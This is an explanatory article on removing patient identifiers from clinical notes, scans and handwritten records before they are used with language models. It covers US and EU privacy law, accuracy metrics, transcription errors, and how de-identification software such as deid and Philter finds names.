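# Removing identifiers from clinical notes before language-model use: methods and privacy limits

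## What identifies a patient in a clinical note, and what must be removed?

Clinical notes are the parts of a medical record that doctors, nurses and therapists write in ordinary language, such as admission notes, progress notes, discharge summaries and letters. They contain much that the record's coded fields leave out, such as why a doctor changed a drug or how a patient lived before a fall, but they also name people. De-identification removes or replaces the words that tie a note to its patient. Hospitals and researchers do this so that notes can be used for purposes beyond that patient's own care. An increasingly common purpose is to give the notes to a large language model, a program that learns to read and write from large amounts of text.

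US law uses the term protected health information (PHI) for health information that someone could tie to a person. De-identification studies use it more narrowly, for the identifying words themselves. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of de-identification as legal rather than technical. That is a fair account of why most institutions do it, since privacy law restricts how they may use identifiable records but largely leaves them free to use de-identified ones. Whether someone could still work out whom a de-identified record describes (re-identification) is a separate question.

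### A sample note

The following discharge note is invented, as are the patient and the town.

> Ellen Parkinson, MRN 4471902, age 91. Admitted 14 March 2025 under Dr Alan Reyes. Retired county judge from Harrow Mills, NH 03699. Son Daniel (603-555-0143) brought her in after the footbridge collapse there that morning. Left hip fracture. Known acquired haemophilia A and Parkinson's disease, on carbidopa-levodopa 25/100 three times daily. Surgery delayed to 17 March to control bleeding. Walking with a frame at discharge.

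A direct identifier, such as the patient's full name or medical record number (MRN), identifies one person by itself. A quasi-identifier does so only in combination with other details. New Hampshire has many 91-year-olds and a fair number of retired judges, but few people are both, and perhaps only one of them comes from Harrow Mills. The rest of the note is clinical content, which is why people want the note.

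Clinical content can also be a quasi-identifier. Acquired haemophilia A, for example, is a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks one of the body's clotting factors. A researcher studying delayed hip surgery needs that diagnosis because it explains the delay, but it also narrows the possible patients to a handful.

| In the note | Kind of detail | Treatment under the US "Safe Harbor" list |
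|---|---|---|
| Ellen Parkinson; 4471902; 603-555-0143 | Direct identifiers | Remove |
| Daniel | Quasi-identifier (a relative's first name) | Remove |
| 91 | Quasi-identifier | Change to "90 or older" |
| 14 March 2025; 17 March | Quasi-identifiers | Keep the year only |
| Harrow Mills; 03699 | Quasi-identifiers | Remove the town; change the ZIP code to 000; the state may stay |
| Dr Alan Reyes | Quasi-identifier (suggests a hospital and a ward) | May stay |
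| Retired county judge; footbridge collapse | Quasi-identifiers | No category of their own; depends on what the hospital knows |
| Acquired haemophilia A | Clinical content and quasi-identifier | Normally stays |
| Hip fracture; Parkinson's disease; the drug and its dose | Clinical content | Stays |

### Where notes meet language models

A note can reach a language model in a prompt, the text that a user or program gives the model as input. A doctor might paste in Ellen Parkinson's note and ask for a summary in plain English. If the model runs on the hospital's own computers, the text stays among people who could already open the record. If an outside company runs the model, the text goes to that company's servers, usually under a contract known in US law as a business associate agreement. Company employees who maintain the service or investigate misuse may be able to read stored prompts.

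Notes can also serve as training data. Developers run a large collection of notes through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts such text better. The people who assemble the collection can read the notes. After training, anyone who can query the model or has a copy of its parameters has some access to whatever it retained from the notes, even without seeing the notes themselves. This group may be far larger than any the hospital has dealt with.

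A hospital exposes patient notes most widely when it releases them as a dataset for other groups to build and test models on. Every recipient can read the notes in full, compare them with newspapers and public registers, and keep a copy that the hospital cannot retrieve.

Ellen Parkinson's privacy can fail in at least three ways along these routes. A program might miss "Daniel" or the telephone number, which better software would fix. It might instead remove every name, date and number correctly but leave the footbridge collapse, from which a neighbour would recognise her at once. Better name detection wouldn't help there, because the identifying detail is part of the clinical story. Or a developer might train a model on the original note, and a stranger might later extract her name from the model. Reports of "leaks" from medical AI often mix up these failures, which need very different remedies.

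### The US rule: a list or an expert

In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) binds "covered entities" (health plans, clearinghouses that process health transactions, and providers that handle certain transactions electronically) and the businesses that work on their behalf. Under section 164.514 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, health information is no longer individually identifiable if it does not identify anyone and the covered entity has no reasonable basis to believe that anyone could use it to identify someone. A hospital can meet that standard by either of two methods, and the rule then places no limits on what it does with the notes. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, says in its guidance that the risk left by both methods is "very small" but "not zero".

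Safe Harbor is the method that works from a list. The hospital removes eighteen categories of identifier, and it has to remove them for the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as for the patient:

- names, places smaller than a state, and dates more exact than a year;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and internet protocol addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
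- vehicle and device identifiers, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

Parts of an identifier count too, so a patient's initials or the last four digits of a social security number have to go.

Places and ages have special rules. A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code (the US postal code) if more than 20,000 people live in the area covered by all ZIP codes starting with those digits. Otherwise it writes 000. HHS lists seventeen prefixes whose areas had 20,000 or fewer people in the 2000 census. One is 036, so 03699 becomes 000 in the table above. HHS warns hospitals not to rely on the list once newer census figures exist. Ages up to 89 may stay as they are. Higher ages become "90 or older", and the hospital must also make any year that would reveal such an age less specific. In the HHS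 example, a record of care in 2010 for a patient born in 1910 has to give the year of birth as "on or before 1920".

The rule requires identifiers to be removed from free text as well as from labelled database fields, provided that they are recognisable as identifiers. This condition matters in notes because some text is ambiguous. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio. The "25/100" in Ellen Parkinson's note, which gives the strength of a tablet, is similarly ambiguous. HHS also considers an intake note that contains the words "Newark, NJ" without context. It allows the hospital to leave them in because they could refer to the patient's home, a previous clinic or the site of a car accident. Harrow Mills must be removed because the sentence plainly gives it as the patient's home. Clinicians' names may stay because the list covers only people connected with the patient.

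After a correct pass through the listed categories, the sample note would look like this:

> [NAME], MRN [NUMBER], age 90 or older. Admitted [DATE] 2025 under Dr Alan Reyes. Retired county judge from [TOWN], NH 000. Son [NAME] ([PHONE]) brought her in after the footbridge collapse there that morning. Left hip fracture. Known acquired haemophilia A and Parkinson's disease, on carbidopa-levodopa 25/100 three times daily. Surgery delayed to [DATE] to control bleeding. Walking with a frame at discharge.

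Most readers would probably say that this still describes one woman. Whether it satisfies Safe Harbor depends on the two parts of the method that software can't apply by matching patterns. One is the catch-all eighteenth category. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as "current President of State University", which only one person can be. "Retired county judge" is less clear, since a state has many of them, and two hospitals could reasonably decide differently.

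The other is a separate condition requiring the hospital to have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify the patient. HHS reads this as clear and direct knowledge, and gives four examples. In the first, the patient's occupation reveals who they are. In the second, the researcher who will receive the data has a relative in it and would recognise the sequence of operations. In the third, the hospital knows that the press has covered a birth of unusually many children. In the fourth, someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a way to identify patients. The footbridge collapse closely resembles the multiple birth. If the hospital knows that a newspaper reported the accident and the injured judge, it has to remove that sentence or make it less specific, even though no list of identifiers includes accidents.

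According to HHS, a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because it has read studies that re-identify patients, since HHS does not expect it to presume that every recipient has those skills. The aim is to keep Safe Harbor simple enough for an ordinary institution to apply. The drawback is that a hospital that knows less has less to do, even though its knowledge is a poor guide to what a determined reader could find out. Several studies also argue that Safe Harbor is inadequate for free text.

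Expert Determination replaces the list with a judgement about risk. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge and experience must conclude that the risk of an expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", taking into account other information the recipient could reasonably get. They must also document how they reached that conclusion. HHS does not set a numerical threshold for "very small" or require the expert to have a particular degree. It explains that the same dataset can be safe with one recipient and unsafe with another. Some experts put an end date on their certificates because computing power and public data keep growing.

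According to HHS, such experts tend to ask whether a detail stays the same over time (a birth date does, a blood sugar reading does not), whether it also appears in a source that includes names, and how far it singles people out. Linking a record to a name requires all three conditions to hold. By the estimates HHS cites, the combination of year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code are unique for more than half. This difference largely justifies where Safe Harbor cuts dates and ZIP codes. The risk also depends on how easily people can get the named data. HHS notes that the voter register was free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same data could carry more risk in North Carolina.

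If the risk is too high, the expert can have details removed, made less specific or slightly altered. A common target is k-anonymity, under which every record must match at least k people on the features that a recipient could use to identify someone. HHS illustrates this with a table of four patients aged 15, 21, 36 and 91. Replacing the ages with "under 30" and "over 30", shortening the ZIP codes and deleting the sex column leaves two pairs of matching records, so k is 2.

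That works well for a table, whose columns are fixed. In a note, the features are whatever the doctor thought worth writing down. Even a very broad age band won't make Ellen Parkinson's note match another patient's while the text still mentions a retired judge and a collapsing footbridge. An expert would need to change these to something like "retired professional" and "accident outdoors", and do the same for every other note in the collection, or else leave in more detail and limit who receives the data. Safe Harbor requires much less reading, so most de-identification software targets its categories.

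### European law: who could identify the patient?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers all information about an identified or identifiable person and does not list which identifiers to remove. Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with codes or invented values so that only someone with extra information, such as a key that matches codes to names, can reverse it. The result is still personal data for whoever holds the key. Data are anonymous, and the GDPR no longer applies, only when nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used.

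US and EU law differ on the routine practice of attaching a code to each de-identified record so that the hospital can find the patient again later. HIPAA allows this if the hospital does not derive the code from information about the patient and does not disclose the matching method, and HHS still treats the record as de-identified. In the EU, the same record would be pseudonymised, and the hospital would have all the duties that apply to personal data.

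In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU considered how the law treats pseudonymised data held by a recipient who never gets the key. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failed banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español and passed some of them, in pseudonymised form, to the consultancy Deloitte. Several of those people complained that no one had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, sided with them. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision, but the Court of Justice set the annulment aside and sent the case back.

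The court gave neither side everything it wanted. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) summarises the judgment as holding that pseudonymised data are not personal data in all cases and for every person, since pseudonymisation may prevent an outsider from identifying anyone. However, the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects the data, so the court judged it from the SRB's point of view, and Deloitte's inability to identify the authors made no difference. The case concerned the regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically, which makes the ruling directly relevant outside those institutions. A case note in the *Global Privacy Law Review*, *Case C-413/23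 P, EDPS v. SRB*, reads the ruling as explicit confirmation of a "relative" approach, in which whether data are personal depends on who holds them.

Suppose a European hospital replaces Ellen Parkinson's identifiers with codes, keeps the key and sends the note to a company that builds language models. The note remains personal data for the hospital, which must tell patients about the recipient. For the company, the note may fall outside the GDPR, but only if the company has no reasonable way to find out who she is. Even without the key, the company could identify her from a local newspaper's report of the footbridge collapse, so the clinical story can determine whether the note is personal data under the relative approach too.

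The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, applies the same idea in its draft general guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* calls this a recipient-specific approach. The board invited comments until 30 October 2026.

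A trained model raises a further problem because it contains no notes to inspect. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. In its view, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and authorities must decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must be very unlikely to reveal personal data about the people in its training set, whether someone extracts the data from the model itself or obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. That assessment must consider all the means someone might reasonably use. A developer can support a claim of anonymity with evidence of how it chose and cleaned the training text, which protections it used during training, and how well the model resisted known attacks. Deleting the notes after training does not meet the test. HHS wrote its guidance with records and tables in mind and offers no comparable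 test for a model.

The EU definition of personal data has been in dispute since 19 November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus amendments. Under the revised Article 4(1), information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as writing the *EDPS v SRB* judgment into the statute. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the EDPS and the EDPB opposed the change in a joint opinion because of its implications for pseudonymised data, and that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Their concern has some basis in the judgment. The court held that whether data are personal depends on the circumstances of each case, and it kept the controller's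 duty to inform whether or not the recipient could identify anyone. A general definition could easily lose those qualifications.

The governments of the member states have mostly favoured caution. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that a leaked compromise text of 20 February 2026 had already dropped the new definition. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) gathered in March, Austria welcomed keeping the old wording, while Sweden wanted to continue discussing a new one. The Council, which represents the governments, announced on 21 October that its agreed position keeps the current definition (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), new wording would clarify pseudonymisation and when a person counts as identifiable. The Council also backed an exception, with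 added safeguards, that would allow sensitive data, including health data, to be used in developing AI systems.

Tar (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* that members of the European Parliament presented a first draft report on 13 July. Parliament had not settled its position when the Council announced its own, and negotiations between the two cannot begin until it does. For now, hospitals work with the existing definition as the court has interpreted it.

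### Recall, precision and F1

Neither legal system sets a pass mark for de-identification software. Researchers score it against a gold standard, a set of notes in which people have marked every identifier by hand. Each marked stretch of text, such as one name or one date, is a span. In the sample note a careful annotator would mark ten: the patient's name, the record number, the age, the two dates, the doctor's name, the town, the ZIP code, the son's name and the telephone number. (Many studies mark clinicians' names even though Safe Harbor does not require it.)

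Suppose a program removes nine stretches of text. Eight are true identifiers, but the ninth is the word "Parkinson's" in "Parkinson's disease", which the program mistook for the patient's surname. The program also missed two identifiers, "Daniel" and "Harrow Mills".

- Recall is the share of true identifiers that the program found: 8 of 10, or 0.80.
- Precision is the share of its removals that really were identifiers: 8 of 9, or about 0.89.
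- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to about 0.84.

F1 gives equal weight to wrong deletions and missed identifiers, although they harm different people. Wrongly deleting "Parkinson's" deprives a researcher of a diagnosis, while missing a telephone number exposes the patient and her family. For privacy, recall is the first figure to check, but it counts a missed "17 March" the same as a missed telephone number.

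High scores can also be misleading when the collection is large. At a recall of 0.99, a thousand notes with ten identifiers each would keep about 100 of their 10,000 identifiers. If the misses fell at random, each note would have about a 0.90 chance (0.99^10) of losing all ten identifiers, so roughly 96 of the thousand notes would still contain at least one. Even a program with perfect recall on Ellen Parkinson's note would leave in the judgeship, the footbridge and the haemophilia, because the annotator marked none of them.

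## How are handwritten and scanned records turned into text and structured data?

Ellen Parkinson's note was stored as typed text, but much of a real patient's record consists of scanned letters, photographs of printed reports and forms that staff filled in by hand. De-identification software works on characters, so these pages have to be converted to text first. *CogStack* (Jackson, Kartoglu and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for searching the records of King's College Hospital in London. About 340,000 of its 8.7 million documents (4%) needed transcription from an image. Some hospital letters need this because staff type them, print them and then scan the printout.

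A page usually goes through six steps: someone captures an image, software finds the layout, a program transcribes the words, a person or program corrects them, another program sorts them into fields, and the last step translates the fields into standard codes. Errors carry over from one step to the next, so a misread dose can harm a patient and a misread name can remain in a note that everyone believes is free of identifiers.

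### From page to text

A scan or photograph captures everything on the page, including the hospital's letterhead, the sticker with the patient's name and barcode, and the doctor's signature. Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*, collected 340 phone photographs of printed ultrasound reports from India, where clinicians photograph such reports to file or send them. Many were blurred, tilted or shadowed, or had print showing through from the back. Some also showed another document in the background, and some of the models tested transcribed that too. In ordinary use, this could copy one patient's name into another patient's record.

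Layout detection finds the blocks of text, tables and checkboxes and determines their reading order. Mistakes at this step can weaken privacy by separating identifiers from the labels that help to find them. A name straight after "Patient:" is easy to find, but if the software reads across two columns instead of down them, the name may end up in the middle of a sentence about blood pressure.

The usual tool for transcription is optical character recognition (OCR), which locates lines of text and matches the shapes in them to characters. Tesseract, a long-established free program, works this way. A vision-language model instead reads the image of the whole page and writes out the text. Neveditsin and colleagues compared eight systems of both kinds on 60 of the photographs, chosen at random and transcribed by hand. They measured the character error rate, which is the number of characters one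 would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. It was 18.9% for Tesseract, between 10% and 14% for four newer OCR systems, and between 3% and 4% for three vision-language models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. These models also copied 93% to 95% of numbers exactly, compared with 67% to 88% for the other systems. However, they are slower. The one with the fewest character errors took about 55 seconds per page, while Tesseract took less than one.

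Those reports were printed. To test handwriting, Jacobs, dos Anjos Botas Beca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models*, asked 33 pharmacists and pharmacy technicians at a Dutch hospital to copy out a list of ten medicines as they would at work. Three OpenAI models read photographs of the lists and were scored out of 40, with four points per medicine for the name, dose, frequency and route. The median score was 38.5 for GPT-4.1, 38 for GPT-4o and 34 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Pages that people found hard to read were also hard for the models. GPT-4.1 misread the dose or frequency in 3% of simple entries, but in 27% of those that gave specific times and 35% of those marked "as needed". Real ward notes are probably harder to read, since their writers are in more of a hurry and don't expect their handwriting to be tested.

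### Why vision-language models invent text

A vision-language model writes its transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the image and the text so far. If the page is clear, the image determines the choice. If the ink is smudged, several tokens may fit it about equally well, and the model chooses between them based on what usually comes next. Unless the model marks the word as illegible, the guess looks just like a correct reading. Classical OCR programs also use some knowledge of language, but much less, so their mistakes are more often obvious, such as "Park1ns0n".

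Jacobs and colleagues saw a model misread the dose in "ciprofloxacin 500 mg" as 30 mg. Ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic, does not come in that strength, and the model replaced it with gliclazide, a diabetes drug that does. They attribute the swap to generative models' tendency to favor coherent output over literal accuracy. The study did not test that explanation, but it fits how the models work.

Models can also add information that is missing from the page. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 200 prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics. Each model read every prescription three times, using an image and a list of fields to fill in. The accuracy scores in this table are F1 scores, with partial credit for near misses except in the medicine table.

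| Model | All fields | Medicines only | Other fields | Invented entries per reading | Blank fields that the model filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 77.8% | 2.95 | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 55.1% | 78.9% | 3.06 | 17.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 64.5% | 49.5% | 78.9% | 2.28 | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.7% | 47.1% | 75.6% | 3.69 | 20.7% |

The medicine scores understate the models' performance because near misses on medicines earned no credit. Most of the invented medication entries were wrong guesses at an active ingredient, which prescriptions rarely include and the models had to supply from memory. It is more worrying that the models filled in fields that were blank on the page. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did this most often, and were also the most willing to attempt words that were hard to read. All four models invented administrative details, such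 as information about the prescriber, between 325 and 770 times in 600 readings.

Somil and colleagues removed patients' names from the images by hand before running any model on them, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model misreads or invents a patient's name. An invented name doesn't expose the patient, but it could link the record to someone else.

One way to limit invented content is to make the model choose from a fixed list. *A Multimodal Pipeline for Clinical Data Extraction* (Schäfer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this, tested on 387 paper reports of suspected transfusion reactions from a German university hospital. The software first finds the blocks of checkboxes. In one version, an OCR program reads the label beside each ticked box and picks the closest entry from the list. In the other, a vision-language model receives only the cropped block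 of checkboxes and chooses from the same list. F1 for the 24 possible findings was 86.3% with OCR and 91.2% with the vision-language model. For the 13 suspected diagnoses, it was 87.2% and 92.8%. Of 24 forms with faint, corrected or ambiguous marks, the vision-language model read 21 correctly and OCR read 16.

Cropping also helps privacy, since the sticker never reaches the model that reads the checkboxes. However, the pipeline's barcode reader was accurate on only about 90% of the patient stickers. If a hospital covered only the stickers whose barcodes its software could decode, roughly one patient in ten would still have a readable name on the form. About 10% of the forms also had handwritten remarks, which the study did not evaluate.

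### Correction works better for drugs than for names

The safest way to correct a transcript is for a person to compare it with the page. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, researchers did this with hospital letters, then replaced the identifiers by hand and gave the text to a language model. Manual checking is feasible for a study of a few hundred patients but not for King's College Hospital's 340,000 images.

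Automatic correction compares each word with a list of known words. It works well for drugs and diagnoses, which have good lists of mostly distinctive terms, but no list contains every surname, and the program may change an unusual one into an ordinary word. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* reports trying a spell-checker on typed notes, where a search for the patient's name misses misspellings such as "Willaim". The spell-checker found few additional identifiers and led to many more wrong deletions.

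### From text to fields and codes

Extraction sorts the text of a record into the columns of a table. Suppose a later page of Ellen Parkinson's record reads "carbidopa-levodopa 25/100 three times daily, son Daniel to give the evening dose". A program can put the drug, strength and frequency into their own columns, but the rest will probably go into a column called "instructions". If the hospital then deletes the name, address and telephone columns and releases the table, Daniel's name will still be in the instructions.

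Extraction also includes judgements about the whole note, such as whether the patient has diabetes. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, tested 46 models on this task at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used 180 admission notes from the NIH's hospital and 200 discharge notes from a hospital in Boston, and asked each model about 29 conditions in every note, one at a time. Llama 3.3 70B, which a hospital can run itself, had an F1 of 72.5%, with 75.6% recall and 69.7% precision. GPT-4, which runs on a company's servers, had an F1 of 70.3%, with lower recall (60.9%) but higher precision (83.1%). Results varied widely by condition. For example, the GPT and Claude models scored about 93% for hypertension but about 77% for drug abuse.

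These models are several generations old, so newer ones may well do better. The reference labels are also imperfect. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled the Boston notes, with a senior radiologist checking samples, but no notes received two independent sets of labels. Still, the result suggests that a hospital gains little accuracy on this task by sending its notes to an outside company, which exposes patient data.

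The last step replaces words with codes from a shared vocabulary and puts them into a standard format. Two common formats are FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which hospitals use to exchange records, and OMOP (named after the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership), a set of tables that researchers use to run the same analysis at many hospitals. In either format, Ellen Parkinson's "acquired haemophilia A" could become the diagnosis code D68.311, with a patient number and a date attached. Coding also introduces errors. On one set of English psychiatric notes, the program that CogStack uses to link medical terms to codes chose the right code for 92.6% of terms when given their locations. Finding the terms was harder, with an F1 of 75%.

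A table of codes can still identify a patient, although it looks much more anonymous than a letter. The code for a rare disease is as much a quasi-identifier as the disease's name, and a computer can search for it more easily. The date of an operation needs the same treatment in a table as in a note. Structuring can also add quasi-identifiers that the existing codes lacked. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that billing codes often omit secondary diagnoses, which is one reason to extract them from notes. A condition mentioned in one sentence of a note then becomes a searchable column. Models trained on such tables can also retain this information.

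### How a transcription error hides a name

Suppose that a nurse wrote this line by hand:

> MRN 4471902. Mrs Parkinson slept badly. Son Daniel rang, will visit Sunday.

The transcription program returns:

> MRN 44719O2. Mrs Parkin son slept badly. Son Denial rang, will visit Sunday.

A simple de-identification program might look for seven digits in a row and for the names the hospital has on file for this patient and her family. It would miss all three identifiers. The record number now contains the letter O in place of a zero. "Parkinson" has become two words, neither of which is a name on file. "Denial" is an ordinary word that doctors often use.

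Better programs allow for spelling mistakes by counting the edit distance between two words, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. In tests of an open-source program for UK records, *Clinical records anonymisation and text extraction (CRATE)* allowed one such error in names of four or more letters. "Denial" is two replacements away from "Daniel", so it would stay in the text, where anyone who knows the family would easily recognise the intended name. Allowing two errors would remove it, but would also delete the word from every note about a patient in denial.

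Names that are also ordinary words are hard to detect even in clean text. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* reports that a trained detector missed nine full names in one test collection, all of them dictionary words such as "Guy" and "Strong". A transcription error can turn any name into an ordinary word. Errors can also make dates harder to detect. Philter, a free de-identification program, missed the mistyped date "3//2019" in the eye-clinic notes described in *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes*.

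Jackson and colleagues came closest to measuring this. Their program looks up the patient's known details and removes any text similar enough to one of them. To test it, they randomly corrupted company addresses from public records and inserted them into 1,000 documents of filler text. In one test they only replaced characters, and in another they also inserted spaces inside words at the same rate to imitate poor OCR.

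| Errors per character | Recall with wrong characters | Recall with wrong characters and extra spaces |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95.5% | 84.5% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 42.3% |
| 20% | 82.0% | 11.0% |

The extra spaces caused most of the drop in recall. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, since a broken word counts as several pieces, but a program that misses 89% of the pieces offers very little protection. Precision stayed above 92% throughout, so someone who checked only what the program had removed would have found little wrong. An error rate near 20% is possible in practice. Tesseract came close to it on the photographed ultrasound reports, although its errors may have been less evenly scattered.

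The CogStack test used addresses and artificial damage, while the evidence on names comes from outside medicine. *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription* (Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 programs on 175 mostly typewritten pages from the archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship. Most programs misread personal names and identity numbers more often than dates and places. Chandra-OCR, for example, reproduced 91% of places exactly but only 59% of personal names. The best program, Qwen 3.6, reproduced 85% of names. Allowing one or two wrong characters raised the scores of several programs substantially. Such small errors are especially bad for privacy because the misread name no longer matches a list, but a person can still recognise it.

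Language models may handle OCR errors better than name lists do. In *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash identified first and last names in historical directories almost equally well from clean text and from error-ridden OCR, though GPT-4o's results declined more consistently. Directories are easier than nurses' notes, however, because every entry has a name in a predictable place.

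No study appears to have transcribed real scanned patient records, run de-identification software on the result and counted the names the software missed because of transcription errors. The prescription, ultrasound and NIH studies all removed identifiers before testing their models. This was right for the patients, but it means that the benchmarks hospitals would use to choose a transcription program don't measure its effect on names.

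### Before or after transcription?

Removing identifiers from the image before transcription seems safer, because the transcription program never receives them. Somil and colleagues did this by hand. On a standard form, software can remove some identifiers by covering the areas where the letterhead, sticker and signature always appear.

To find a name in the middle of a handwritten paragraph, a program has to read the paragraph. *Exploring AI-Based System Design for Pixel-Level Protected Health Information Detection* (Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for patient details printed on X-rays and other scans. It locates the text, reads it and then decides which parts identify the patient. Using a specialised model for each stage gave the best balance of accuracy, speed and cost. Applied to a page of notes, this approach means transcribing the page twice,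 first to find the names and then, after blacking them out, to get the text. If the first program misreads "Daniel" and leaves it in the image, a better second program may read it correctly and include it in the text. *Vision Token Masking Alone Cannot Prevent PHI Leakage in Medical Document OCR* (Young, 2025) tested hiding identifiers inside the model as it read the page, but in this small test on artificial bills, the model still output record numbers.

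Most pipelines remove identifiers after transcription, so they depend on the transcription being accurate. *Deep learning-based NLP data pipeline for EHR-scanned document information extraction* describes a typical design. The software looks up the patient's name and record number in the hospital's database, masks exact matches in the OCR text, and masks anything in the form XX/XX/XXXX as a date. A single wrong character could cause any of these checks to miss an identifier.

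Because transcription comes before de-identification, whoever runs the transcription program receives the whole page. If that is an outside company, it gets the name, the sticker, the signature and anything else in the photograph. A contract can restrict what the company does with the image, but the hospital can't claim that it sent de-identified data. The European "relative" approach wouldn't help either, since the company can identify a patient from the name on the page without other information. For this kind of reason, Mariño and colleagues tested only programs they could run themselves, although they had permission to publish the pages.

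The gap in accuracy between in-house and outside transcription, once large, has narrowed. Ameer, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *A hybrid deep learning–based OCR model for handwritten medical prescriptions*, compared GPT-4o with free programs that run locally, one for print and another for handwriting. GPT-4o and the local programs had character error rates of 3.4% and 4.1% respectively, although many of the 508 images showed printed labels and packaging. The small vision-language models in the ultrasound study did about as well on photographs, and two of the three needed only one graphics card with about 20 gigabytes of memory.

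Most hospitals would probably do better to cover the fixed areas of standard forms first, then transcribe the rest on their own computers, and then search the text for the names of the patient and relatives, allowing for some misreadings. A person should check doubtful words against the image. The image has to stay in the hospital because it still shows every name the software removed from the text.

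## How does software find the identifiers in a note?

Most de-identification programs first detect identifiers and then replace them. The detector produces a list of spans, each with a start, an end and a category. In the sample note, "Ellen Parkinson" runs from character 0 to character 15 and has the category "patient name". Separate code then replaces those characters and copies everything else unchanged. *TIDE 2.0* (Posada, Datta and Desai, 2026) describes a Stanford program that stores the list of spans before it changes any text. A reviewer can check the list, and the hospital can later install a better detector without replacing the rest of the program.

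### Patterns and word lists

A pattern, or regular expression, describes the shape of a piece of text. "Three digits, a hyphen, three digits, a hyphen, four digits" matches 603-555-0143 and any other US telephone number in that format. Patterns suit numbers, dates and email addresses. Names have no fixed shape, so programs look them up in lists and check the words around them.

*Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* describes deid, a free program that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built around nursing notes from intensive care. Its patterns take account of context. Deid doesn't treat a number as a telephone number if it follows a term such as "tidal volume" (the amount of air in a breath), even if it has the right format, and it treats a number from 90 to 125 as an age only beside words such as "age" or "years old". On the sample note, deid should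 find both the telephone number and "91".

For names, deid combines four methods:

1. It searches for the names of patients and staff that the hospital has on file.
2. It looks up every word in lists of names from the US census. If a name is not also an English word or a medical term, deid removes it everywhere. Otherwise, deid removes it only where the neighbouring words suggest a name, such as a first name followed by a surname.
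3. It checks the words beside names it has already found, and beside cues such as "Dr", "wife" and "son".
4. It scans the note again for every name it has found there or in the same patient's earlier notes.

"Reyes" follows "Dr Alan" and "Daniel" follows "Son", so the cues are enough to identify both names. The final scan would also catch "Daniel" in a later "Daniel rang", which has no cue. "Parkinson" is a medical term as well as a surname, but it comes straight after "Ellen", so deid would remove it. The final scan might then delete it from "Parkinson's disease" too. The developers expected this kind of error and made their development notes harder by adding phrases such as "Parkinson's tremor". For "Harrow Mills", deid would probably depend on its list of local places, which each hospital has to compile for its own area.

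deid keeps a word unless something marks it as an identifier. Philter does the opposite and removes a word unless something marks it as safe. Norgeot, Muenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, chose this approach because they believed that ordinary medical words vary less between hospitals than identifiers do. Philter splits the note into words and then applies its rules in a fixed order. A set of 133 patterns marks safe phrases, and another 171 mark predictable identifiers such as email addresses. A standard language tool labels each word's part of speech, which helps to separate "White fluid" from "John White". Philter marks proper nouns that appear on its lists of names as identifiers. It then compares most of the remaining words with a list of about 195,000 medical terms and common English words, and removes any that are missing from it.

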